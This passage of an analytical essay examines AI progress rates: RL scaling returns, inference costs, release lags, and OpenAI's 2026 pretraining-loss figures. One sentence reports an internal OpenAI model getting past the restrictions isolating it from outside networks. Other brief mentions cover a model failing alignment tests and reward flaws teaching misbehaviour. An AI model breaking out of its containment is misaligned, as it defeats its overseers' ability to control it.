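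Ord has tried to estimate these shares from the few charts that companies have published. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he argues that most of the gains came from longer answers. RL improved the first reasoning models somewhat even when their answers stayed the same length, but it helped much more by letting them make good use of answers about 30 times as long.

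Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), then calculated how much compute further gains would require. He started with two charts from OpenAI's launch of o1, which show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rising with RL compute in one and inference compute in the other. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord could tell that both axes were logarithmic and that each covered about a hundredfold range.

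Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line was half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take about 10,000 times the compute. A later chart from the launch of o3 fits this estimate, with the score on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

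Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in RL compute gives the same boost as letting a model write about three times as many tokens. He found that o1 needed roughly three times as many tokens to match o3, which was trained with about ten times as much RL compute. He saw the same threefold difference in tokens between o3 and GPT-5 on tests of coding and science, and took this as a sign that OpenAI had increased RL compute tenfold again.

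Pretraining gives a far better return than RL. Using other researchers' estimates, Ord calculates that a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, the usual step between numbered GPT models, improves a model about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. By his rule, achieving the same improvement through RL would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* supports the first half of this calculation. It estimates that replacing a tenfold increase in training compute takes about a 25-fold increase in inference compute, close to the 32-fold increase that Ord's figures imply.

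RL's return is poor, probably because it gives a model little to learn from. Pretraining corrects the model on every token, but in RL a model may write thousands of tokens and then receive a single score for the whole attempt. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

Yet RL was a bargain at first, because companies started with so little of it. The table below takes pretraining compute as 1 and shows what each tenfold increase in RL does to the total:

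| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8x |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5x |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2x |

By Ord's rule, tripling the length of a model's answers improves performance as much as a tenfold increase in RL compute. Suppose a company spends $100 million on pretraining and another $100 million on running its models. Tripling the length of their answers would cost an extra $200 million. Raising RL compute from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute would give the same improvement for $9 million, and raising it from 10% to 100% would cost $90 million. The next tenfold increase would cost $900 million, so longer answers would then be cheaper.

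Ord thought xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 in July 2025, because a chart at its launch suggested that RL had used as much compute as pretraining. He believed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. He estimated that RL compute had grown about a millionfold by October 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase in RL compute would multiply the total cost a millionfold. Grok 4 was trained in a data center with 200,000 chips, so this would mean using a million data centers of that size.

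He does not think progress will stop. The academic version of the essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, concludes that most future gains from this approach will require ever longer answers, and therefore much higher running costs. In 2026 he predicted that progress would slow slightly that year and noticeably from 2027. He thought companies could still increase RL compute about tenfold before it matched pretraining compute, and perhaps tenfold again after that, since GPT-4.5 had shown they could afford much larger runs.

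The step from o1 to o3 gives a rough estimate of how much this remaining growth could add. If the tenfold increase in RL compute produced the entire 6.5-point gain, two more such increases would add about 13 points, or less than a year of progress at the recent pace.

### How catching up bends a trend

The same figure can show how a burst of RL spending produces a faster trend that looks permanent. Suppose that a company's training compute grows fivefold a year and that everything except RL adds 8 ECI points a year, as it did before 2024. RL starts at 2% of training compute, and the company increases RL compute 15-fold each year, a rate chosen to bring the total close to the observed trend. Each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 6.5 points, so a 15-fold increase adds $6.5 \times \log_{10} 15$, or about 7.6 points a year.

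| Year | RL's share at year's end | Growth in RL compute | Points from RL | Total points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 15x | 7.6 | 15.6 |
| 2 | 18% | 15x | 7.6 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 54% | 15x | 7.6 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 54% | 5x | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 54% | 5x | 4.5 | 12.5 |

For three years, progress runs at nearly twice the old rate and plots as a straight line. By then RL makes up more than half of the budget and can't keep growing faster than the budget itself. Progress slows by a fifth in the fourth year, even though the method still works and the company is spending more than ever. Nobody could have predicted the slowdown from the first three years' scores alone.

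Someone who could see the compute budget would have had a warning of the slowdown, because in the third year RL takes so much of the compute that pretraining compute grows only 2.8-fold instead of fivefold. The table ignores any harm that slower pretraining growth does to the model, so the real slowdown might begin earlier.

Still, the pace in this example doesn't fall back to 8 points a year, because RL continues to grow with the budget. The company also keeps the 23 points that RL added in the first three years, which would have taken almost three years at the old rate. Progress would slow further if each tenfold increase in RL helped less than the last, or if the total budget grew more slowly. If the budget only doubled each year, RL would add 2 points a year, and pretraining would contribute less too.

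### Longer tasks and cheaper answers

Ord's critics mostly accept that growth in RL spending had to slow relative to budgets at some point, but they question his view that companies now make progress mainly by spending more on each answer.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, points out that the cost of running a model can rise for two reasons. The model may be doing longer tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or it may be getting more expensive relative to a person doing the same work. Only the second brings AI closer to the point where it is no longer worth using.

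Suppose a skilled person costs $100 an hour. One model can do one-hour tasks for $5 each, and its successor can do four-hour tasks for $20 each. The cost per task has quadrupled, but both models cost 5% as much as the person, so the company could repeat the step many times. If the successor cost $200 for a four-hour task, the cost would rise from 5% to 50% of the person's, and another such step would make the model more expensive than the person.

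Redwood Research expects each model's cost to rise in proportion to the length of the task up to some point, after which extra compute helps less and less. Better models move that point to longer tasks. Redwood suggests that most progress in 2025 was of this sustainable kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on spending much more on compute relative to the cost of a human doing the same work.

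The charts in the essay use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't show which kind of increase happened. One commenter suggested checking whether the cost per task doubles faster than the time horizon. If it does, companies are paying more for each hour of human work that their models replace.

MIRI's findings fit Redwood Research's account fairly well. Newer models score higher with the same number of tokens, and they can use more tokens before they stop improving. But the gain from each additional token shows no consistent trend. Larger models also gain more from extra tokens on long, hard tasks, so better pretraining can make longer reasoning more useful.

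A second reply is that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes this argument, though it calls Ord's framing useful. Epoch AI later estimated that this cost falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 30-fold increase in cost from longer answers would disappear in about 16 months. MIRI reports a much faster fall, about 73-fold a year, in the cost of running one set of benchmarks, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. At MIRI's rate, the same increase would disappear in less than 10 months.

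This is a good answer to the worry that reasoning models will be too expensive for ordinary use, but a weaker one to Ord's forecast about the frontier. The prices of the newest, best models have always yet to fall, and each year's best models cost more to run than the previous year's.

Cheaper answers do make RL training data cheaper, however, because a model has to write out huge numbers of attempts. MIRI notes that the cost of producing good examples of reasoning for post-training is collapsing. Ord's calculation, like the 2022 scaling law, holds methods fixed. But if the same RL budget buys several times as many useful attempts each year, gains can continue after spending stops growing unusually fast.

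Epoch AI also thinks the evidence on RL scaling is thin, which is fair. The 10,000-fold figure comes mostly from charts of one company's models on versions of one mathematics competition, and Ord acknowledges that he could not check it against training curves from other companies. His claim that GPT-5 used ten times as much RL compute as o3 is an inference. RL methods were also very new in 2024, so their efficiency then is a poor guide to how efficient they will become.

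### Does RL add abilities or draw them out?

Whether the boost continues also depends on what RL does to a model. Pachocki thinks it mainly draws out latent abilities. He writes in OpenAI's account of its loss record that GPT-4 could already use written-out reasoning productively, and that this led the company to create reasoning models.

If he is right, RL can draw only a limited amount out of each base model, and the returns will shrink as companies approach that limit. But a better base model would give RL new abilities to work with, so the boost could happen again with every improvement in pretraining. Companies could apply a similar amount of RL to each stronger base model and would not need a millionfold increase in RL compute.

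Ord gives RL more credit. He notes that it has a record of taking AI systems past human level by finding methods nobody taught them, which ordinary pretraining on human text is less suited to do. His concern is how much it would cost to do this with language models. A limit set by cost is easier to overcome than one set by the base model, because cheaper chips and better methods would both raise it.

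Kaplan evidently thinks that RL can still improve models a lot. He objects to capping pretraining partly because companies would respond by applying very intensive RL to smaller base models, which would be a minor concern if RL had few gains left. Intensive RL worries him because Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, the simulated tasks on which a model trains, and a badly designed reward in even one of them can teach a model to misbehave.

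### Gains since 2025

The boost does not seem to have ended soon after Ord wrote in October 2025, because models with unchanged pretraining kept improving quickly, at least at first. On the ECI, Epoch AI scores GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.0 and GPT-5.2 Pro, from December, at 155.1, a rate of about 15 points a year. Zvi observes that GPT-5.2's pretraining loss was still close to GPT-4's. The extra compute that Pro versions use explains little of the gain, since GPT-5 Pro had scored only 0.3 points above the standard GPT-5.

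In Anthropic's figures, the loss fell only from 0.250 to 0.248 between Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in August, but the AECI score rose from 169.9 to 174.6. Something after pretraining was probably still adding several points in two months. Kaplan's data don't show how much RL or inference compute this took, so Ord could be right about the compute required even though the gains continued.

The best ECI score overall rose 15 points, from 147.5 in June 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026. Each score has a margin of error of roughly three points, so there could have been a small slowdown, but a return to 8 points a year is very unlikely. On Anthropic's index, progress has been about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before, according to METR's findings as reported by Infobae.

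This doesn't cleanly test Ord's argument, because pretraining began improving again in 2026 at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Better base models may have arrived just as the easy gains from RL were running out, in which case total progress would not dip. They may also have made RL more productive. His main forecast is for 2027, and outsiders can judge it only if companies disclose how much of their training compute goes to RL.

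## How the delay between research and release distorts a single year

Most people will judge Ord's forecast for 2027 by the models companies release, which contain research that is months or years old. The release lag is the time between a method's discovery and its appearance in a released model. This lag varies by kind of research and from year to year, so a single year of releases can look much better or worse than the research behind it.

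### From an idea to a released model

New pretraining methods take the longest to reach a released model. Researchers try the method on small models, check that it still helps in larger ones, and then wait for the company's next large training run. The resulting model then goes through post-training and safety testing before release. Developers can skip much of this with a new post-training method, because they can apply it to a base model they already have.

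GPT-4.5 shows how long the preparation can take. In an OpenAI video summarized in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, team members say the project began about two years earlier and took about a year of work before the training run started. The model designers and the people building the computer systems began working closely together six to nine months before the run. A team member quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* mentions "very large de-risking runs", trials meant to catch problems before the expensive run begins. Even so, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, a central problem was that changes to pretraining worked in smaller models but not in larger ones.

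Developers can adjust some things during a training run, and the GPT-4.5 team made changes partway through that helped more than expected. But a new architecture usually has to wait for the next run. If a company starts one large run a year, a method that becomes ready at a random time waits six months on average.

The run itself adds more months. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have grown 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, but that runs of more than about nine months are probably wasteful, because a company that starts later can use better methods and chips. Suppose a model must be finished by a fixed date, and the run lasts $T$ years. If methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate $g$, and the company can't upgrade them during the run, the effective compute by the deadline is proportional to

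$$T\,e^{-gT}$$

A longer training run gives more time to train but has to start earlier, with worse chips and algorithms. The best length is $T = 1/g$, where $g$ is the combined annual growth rate of the two, in logarithmic terms. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and chips 1.35x, which gives $g = \ln(4.05) = 1.40$ and a best length of 8.6 months. With Ho's guess of 10x a year for algorithms, the best length would be 4.6 months. Faster research therefore gives companies a reason to shorten their runs, which also shortens the release lag.

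Companies rarely publish a full timeline, but the dates of some steps are known:

| Step | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Success in a small model to use in a large released one | Muon, from a speedrun record in October 2024 to Kimi K2 in July 2025 | 9 months |
| Research breakthrough to released model | OpenAI's reasoning work, from Q* at the end of 2023 to o1-preview in September 2024 | About 9 months |
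| Preparation before the main training run | GPT-4.5 | About a year |
| End of pretraining to release | GPT-4, August 2022 to March 2023 | 7 months |
| Training to release | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | 2 to 5 months |
| End of pretraining to planned release | Meta's Avocado, 2026 | 2.5 months, later extended to at least 4 |

Q* was an internal model that reportedly solved mathematics problems it had not seen before. Like Muon, it took about nine months to reach users. A pretraining method could easily take twice as long. For example, it might need three months of larger tests, six months of waiting, a six-month run, and four months of post-training and testing, for a total of 19 months. Brockman's remark that GPT-5.5 came at the end of two years of research is consistent with a delay of this length.

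A late release doesn't always mean better methods are on the way. The Indian Express' *Meta delays rollout of new AI model after performance concerns* reports that Meta began post-training its Avocado model in January 2026 and aimed for a mid-March release, but postponed it to at least May because it performed worse than Google's Gemini 3 in internal tests.

Safety testing is the hardest stage to measure. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collects public information on how long outside evaluators get to test a model before release, but warns that companies often don't disclose this time.

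### Waiting for chips

Developers may have to wait for hardware that doesn't exist yet before they can release a much larger model. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considers unrealistic. Releasing one every three years would still require roughly fivefold yearly growth.

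The industry has increased training compute fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years. GPT-4 came out 33 months after GPT-3, which fits this schedule well. The next hundredfold increase would have been due around January 2026, so it was too early to expect one when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, even if scaling still worked perfectly.

The chips must also be able to work together. In autumn 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis was thought to be the only single data center large enough for a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI had already needed more than one cluster of chips to train GPT-4.5, which meant changing its training software. Transformer argues that OpenAI could have waited another year and released a larger GPT-5, but competition pushed it to release a smaller reasoning model instead.

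Serving a model to users creates a separate delay. A model runs most efficiently when its parameters fit in the fast memory of a few closely connected chips. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of this memory. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least four such servers, not counting the memory needed for users' conversations. Newer systems connect many more chips, but companies need time to install enough of them for hundreds of millions of users.

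When GPT-4.5 came out, OpenAI hadn't decided whether to keep offering it to developers in the long term, because it cost so much to run (Fortune, 2025). In August 2025, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the capacity to offer them (Roytburg, 2025).

### Large models kept in-house

A company may also keep a large model for itself and use it to train a smaller one that is cheaper to sell. The best-known reported case is Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic never released. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic used it to improve Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a denial from Amodei conflicts with that report. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* took the denial as a rejection of the whole story.

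Both accounts could be true, because Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training dates that Amodei gave fit the version released in June 2024, but not the improved version from October. SemiAnalysis may have meant the improved version, although Amodei didn't distinguish between the two in his denial.

Both versions of Sonnet had the same pretraining loss, so the improvement probably came from post-training, where a larger model's examples and judgments would have been useful. But the improvement was small, so if Opus contributed only to that upgrade, it can't explain much of Sonnet's success.

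Other companies also released few large models in this period. Understanding AI noted in December 2024 that Google had not released a large successor to Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced a year earlier, though Google said its mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro performed about as well. SemiAnalysis hinted that OpenAI was using Orion to train smaller models. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 two months later, so any in-house use only delayed its release.

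Research can look slower than it is when a lab keeps a large model in-house and uses it to train a smaller one for release. The public sees only the abilities that carry over to the smaller model, and sees them later. The smaller model may be much cheaper but perform little better than the best model already available, and most charts of progress show the best available performance.

### A two-year cycle

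A simple example shows how much an irregular release schedule can distort yearly progress. Suppose research makes training four times as efficient every year, the rate Amodei guessed, and a company trains a new base model only every second year, using the best methods it has at that point. For simplicity, assume training takes no time.

Suppose also that each fourfold gain in the base model's efficiency adds 6 ECI points, and that better post-training adds 8 points every year. These figures are invented, but they add up to an average of 14 points a year, close to the recent trend.

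| Year | Efficiency of the best methods | Efficiency of the released base model | Points from the base model | Points from post-training | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x | | | |
| 1 | 4x | 1x | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 16x | 16x | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 3 | 64x | 16x | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 256x | 256x | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The released base model doesn't improve in the first year and then becomes 16 times as efficient in the second, even though research continued at a constant speed. Someone comparing the second and third years would report that progress had slowed by 60%. A year later, the same person would report that it had become two and a half times as fast. Averaging any two consecutive years gives the correct figure of 14 points.

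Post-training hides the years when the base model doesn't improve, because the finished model still improves every year. If post-training contributed more, those years would be even harder to see. For example, if it added 12 points a year and each fourfold gain in the base model added only 2, the yearly totals would alternate between 12 and 16. Each ECI score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so many observers would see steady progress and not notice that the base model had not improved. According to Zvi, something similar happened at OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

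Competition can make yearly gains more even. If an equally good rival replaced its base model in the odd years, the best released model would gain 14 points every year. The best score across the industry is therefore usually a better guide to research than any one company's releases. It is less helpful when companies have to wait for the same new chips, because their flat years then coincide.

### When the delay itself changes

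A constant lag doesn't affect the measured pace. If every method took exactly 12 months to reach users, a chart of released models would look like a chart of research moved a year to the right, with the same slope. A changing lag does alter the slope:

$$\text{released pace} = \text{research pace} \times (1 - \text{change in lag per year})$$

How much released models improve in a year depends on the pace of research when researchers developed the methods, and on whether the lag before release changed. Suppose research adds 14 points a year. If the lag grows from 9 months to 12 over a year, that year's releases add only 9 months of research progress, or 10.5 points. If it shrinks from 9 months to 6, they add 15 months of progress, or 17.5 points.

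A shrinking lag can produce only limited false acceleration, because the lag can't fall below zero. Ending a nine-month lag would add 10.5 points once, and the pace would then return to 14 points a year.

Because of this limit, a shorter lag could explain at most part of the faster progress since 2024. If research had not sped up at all, the lag would have had to shrink by 0.9 months every month to produce the 90% speed-up that Epoch AI dates to April 2024. By June 2026, it would have fallen by almost two years. GPT-4.5 took roughly that long from the start of the project to release, so almost no delay would remain. Yet companies still take months to release models they have finished training.

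The delay between research and release has no upper limit, and in 2026 companies held back several of their strongest models. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) reports that OpenAI canceled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its developer conference, after the model failed alignment tests. It also reports that Google at first offered Gemini 4 Argon only to selected cybersecurity workers, and that Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a few organizations.

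Safety and security problems have also delayed training. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after an internal research model got past the restrictions that isolated it from outside networks, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). OpenAI says its stricter requirements may slow releases. Anthropic postponed pretraining for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. If such measures lengthened the average lag by two months over a year, released models would appear to improve a sixth more slowly than the research behind them.

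Staged releases also make release dates less clear. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on July 9, 2026, after a limited preview, according to its *GPT-5.6* (2026). A chart that dates models by preview will show a shorter lag than one that dates them by general availability. If previews become longer or more common, the two charts will also show different rates of progress.

### How to tell a delay from a slowdown

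Someone who believes in steady progress can use the release lag to excuse any flat stretch by saying that better methods exist but haven't reached users, and outsiders usually can't check. Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher, answered claims that pretraining was over by pointing out that huge data centers take time to build, and added, "let the labs cook". He was right about the construction, but he didn't say when a lack of progress would prove him wrong.

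A testable version has to say how much progress is hidden and when it will appear. If research adds 14 points a year and released models stay flat for a year, companies should have about 14 points of extra progress waiting. After two flat years, they should have 28. The table shows what different explanations predict after one flat year, if the normal pace was 14 points:

| Explanation of the flat year | Total gain by the end of the second year | Gain in the third year |
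|---|---|---|
| A temporary delay, now over | 28 | 14 |
| Research stopped for a year | 14 | 14 |
| The lag became a year longer and stayed there | 14 | 14 |
| Research stopped for a year, then resumed at half speed | 7 | 7 |

If a delay is temporary, releases should catch up with research and then return to their old pace. If progress is much faster after the catch-up, something else has changed too. A year without research and a permanently longer lag look the same in released models, so telling them apart requires evidence about unreleased models.

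Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, while no later model has led for much more than three months. GPT-4 kept its lead partly because it was so far ahead of its competitors. But the long lead is also consistent with a delay between research and release, since OpenAI had unreleased progress by the end of 2023, in the form of Q*, and scores rose quickly after it released reasoning models in 2024.

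After the flat year, progress stayed nearly twice as fast as before. A delay between research and release can explain the flat year but not the two years of faster progress. The flat year also lowers the estimated pace before 2024, so the true acceleration may be smaller than it looks.

Transformer called the 2025 lull in pretraining a pause that new data centers would end, and You's forecast was that no new 10²⁷ FLOP pretraining run would happen until 2027. OpenAI's pretraining loss then fell steeply in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mostly to long-term investments in research and compute. The drop supports Transformer's view that the lull was temporary, but it doesn't show whether You's forecast was right, because OpenAI hasn't said how large the runs were.

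A company almost always has a better model in development than any it has released. If its models improve by 14 points a year and it releases them after a constant six-month delay, its best internal model will always be about 7 points ahead of its best released one. A better unreleased model can therefore explain a slowdown only if that gap has grown.

Altman's statement in August 2025 doesn't show that the delay had grown. He was defending GPT-5's troubled launch and arguing for trillions of dollars of spending on data centers, so he had reasons to stress what OpenAI was holding back. GPT-5.2 Pro, released four months later, was ahead of GPT-5 by roughly four months of normal progress. If OpenAI had a much larger backlog in August, that backlog wasn't released that year.

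The evidence from late 2026 is stronger. Business Today, citing the news site Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models far more capable than their public ones. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could look roughly on trend apart from one jump, but that progress is clearly accelerating when its unreleased models are included.

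Sometimes, though, no stronger model exists yet because researchers have tested the new methods only at small scale. Public experiments such as the NanoGPT speedrun can then help show whether research is advancing, since their results don't depend on a product release. But progress on any one of them can stall while other research advances, as it did on the speedrun for eight months in 2025, so a claim that research has slowed needs evidence from several such experiments.

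## What OpenAI's pretraining record shows, 2022 to 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 to one it had not released, which gave outsiders a much better view of its research. The loss barely changed between early 2023 and late 2025, then fell steeply in 2026. Pachocki published the figures to argue that AI companies should agree on a limit for pretraining loss, and not cross it until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. He acknowledged that the figures would also help OpenAI's competitors.

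### The published losses

OpenAI measured log-perplexity on its own internal code, the metric it relies on most to judge its pretraining. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test as a fixed snapshot of that code, which OpenAI held out of the training data. The series starts with GPT-3.5 because GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on different kinds of text, so how well they predict code is a weak indicator of their general ability.

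The table lists the main points. Its last column converts each loss $L$ into $e^{-L}$, the probability that the model typically gave to the correct next token.

| Model | Released | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
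| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4 | about 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | close to GPT-4.5 | about 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | about 0.82 | 44% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Internal model | Unreleased | about 0.73 | 48% |

The figures with three decimals come from Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, which IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* summarizes. The comparisons for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 come from Zvi, who dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3, in early 2026.

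A rise from 40% to 47% makes a large difference over a whole text because the probabilities multiply. If GPT-5.2's loss was 0.90, GPT-6.2 would typically give a 100-token passage of real code a probability about a million times as high as GPT-5.2 would. The loss fell by about 0.14 in the 11 months between these two models, compared with about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Much of the flat stretch comes from OpenAI reusing a base model rather than from new training runs that each failed to improve. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains that most of the company's models are modifications of one another, and names only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 as recent base models at the time of writing.

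Efficiency can also improve while loss stays flat, which a chart of loss against date doesn't show. GPT-4o matched GPT-4's loss at a much lower price, and GPT-5.5 seems to have matched the loss of the expensive GPT-4.5.

### METR's two lines

Two days later, Cotra and Denain published METR's analysis. They plotted each model's loss against its release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, choosing the break date and slopes that gave the smallest errors. The best fit put the break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left out the internal model. Its loss is lower than GPT-6.2's, so including it at a November date would probably have made the second line steeper.

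The figure of seven depends on the baseline period. The first line treats 2022 to early 2026 as one steady trend, but nearly all of the improvement in those years came with GPT-4. If the comparison started with GPT-4, the earlier slope would be close to zero and the ratio would be much larger than seven. The 2026 pace is only 2.7 times the average for the whole period from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2, which is about 0.058 a year.

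The second line is also based on only a few models released over about nine months, so its exact slope is uncertain. The change of direction is much more certain because, apart from GPT-4.5, the listed models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 differ by only about 0.01, and the drop that followed was roughly 14 times as large.

A scaling law would lead one to expect the opposite, a line that gradually flattens. In its simplest form, the law says that

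$$L = E + kC^{-\gamma}$$

where $C$ is effective compute, $E$ is the lowest possible loss, and $k$ and $\gamma$ are constants. If effective compute grows at a continuous rate $g$, the loss falls at a speed of

$$-\frac{dL}{dt} = \gamma\, g\,(L-E)$$

If effective compute grows at a constant rate $g$, loss falls more and more slowly because the reducible loss, $L-E$, keeps shrinking. A steeper fall requires a higher $g$. Where METR's two lines meet, the reducible loss is the same on both sides, so a slope 7.1 times as steep requires $g$ to be 7.1 times as high, whatever the values of $E$ and $\gamma$. Because $g$ is an exponential growth rate, if effective compute had been growing 1.5-fold a year, it would now be growing about 18-fold a year.

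### From loss to effective compute

Converting these slopes into growth rates requires knowing the floor, $E$. The internal model shows only that $E$ is below about 0.73 for this code.

The next table gives the growth in effective compute for several possible floors. It uses the 2022 scaling law's exponent of 0.154 and a loss of 0.88 at the break, which is roughly where METR's second line would start if it passed through GPT-6.2.

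| Assumed floor | Yearly growth before February 2026 | Yearly growth just after | Average yearly growth from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3x | 6x | 1.7x |
| 0.5 | 1.5x | 14x | 2.2x |
| 0.6 | 1.7x | 37x | 3.2x |
| 0.7 | 2.2x | 280x | 9.2x |

Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year, and Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for algorithms is 2.8-fold, which makes a combined rate of 14-fold a year. If the floor is near 0.5, OpenAI's pretraining advanced at this normal rate in 2026, after three years of slower progress. If the floor is 0.6 or higher, 2026 was much faster than normal. But even with a floor of 0.7, average growth since GPT-4 was below 14-fold a year, so the whole drop could be OpenAI catching up to where steady progress would have taken it.

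These numbers are rough because the exponent comes from general text and 2022 methods. A smaller exponent for OpenAI's code would raise every figure in the table. Even so, they show that a sevenfold change in slope doesn't require research across the industry to have become seven times as fast.

Cotra and Denain write that more data would help to interpret the acceleration. Each model's training compute would help most. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wants the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Larger runs would explain the drop if the 2026 models fell on the same curve as the older ones, while better data or methods would explain it if they fell well below that curve. Knowing when OpenAI finished each base model would also help to distinguish faster research from a shorter delay before release.

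### Why loss fell in 2026

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation. It also says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. OpenAI has far better information about this than anyone outside the company, and Pachocki had little reason to play down AI's contribution so far, since he was also warning that AI may soon transform pretraining research. But he groups research with compute and doesn't say how much each factor contributed.

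Observers have suggested four explanations, which can overlap:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI repaired its pretraining and used two years of stored research | A fast fall, then a return to an ordinary pace | The long flat stretch and Brockman's remark about two years of research |
| Much larger training runs | No break on a chart of loss against training compute, and a slowdown when budgets stop growing so fast | OpenAI credits investment in compute but doesn't give the size of the runs |
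| AI helped design the models | Continued or faster improvement, even with the same compute | OpenAI reports some contribution to the newest models |
| The test exaggerates the change | No comparable break on other text or with another unit of measurement | A tokenizer change and a small test set, but also large gains in ability |

#### Stored research

The pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026) gives the fullest version of the first explanation in *gw's Shortform*. It begins with Spud, OpenAI's name for the model that became GPT-5.5. Greg Brockman described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and gw dates it to about March 2026, close to METR's break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years, so it had unused methods and opportunities to train larger models.

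gw guesses that GPT-6.2, or an internal model with the same pretraining, was the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That would put five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2's base model. Outside estimates put a company's largest training runs at three to four months, which leaves enough time for OpenAI to fix its pretraining problems, add two years of ordinary human research, and then train larger models in a few steps that may have overlapped.

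gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat", and criticizes METR for leaving it out of its report. The criticism of METR's chart as "clickbaity" is harsher than the chart deserves, since the fit describes the data correctly. But gw is right that readers will take a sevenfold acceleration as a forecast unless someone tells them about the backlog.

If GPT-5.5's loss was close to GPT-4.5's, about four-fifths of the fall in loss from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 came after Spud. The stored research may have let OpenAI match its most expensive older model at a price it could afford, and the larger runs that followed may have produced most of the fall. The first two explanations would then describe successive stages of the same recovery.

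*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes how such a recovery could happen if companies agreed to cap pretraining loss but kept researching. Unused algorithmic improvements would build up, and a company that later broke the cap could progress very fast until it was close to its original trend. OpenAI had no cap between 2023 and 2025, but problems with large runs could have had the same effect.

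#### Larger runs and AI help

Larger runs would be the least surprising cause, and the easiest to check if OpenAI published its training compute. If new data centers let OpenAI make its runs several times larger in 2026, it could sustain that growth only by continuing to add capacity just as quickly.

If AI contributed, the pace could keep rising even after OpenAI had used up its backlog, because better models would help researchers find better pretraining methods, which would lead to still better models. The timing is evidence against AI being the main cause in 2026. OpenAI mentions meaningful AI contributions to design only for its most recent models, but the loss had started falling by early in the year. AI could still have sped up experiments and coding for earlier models without contributing to their design.

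#### A flaw in the measurement

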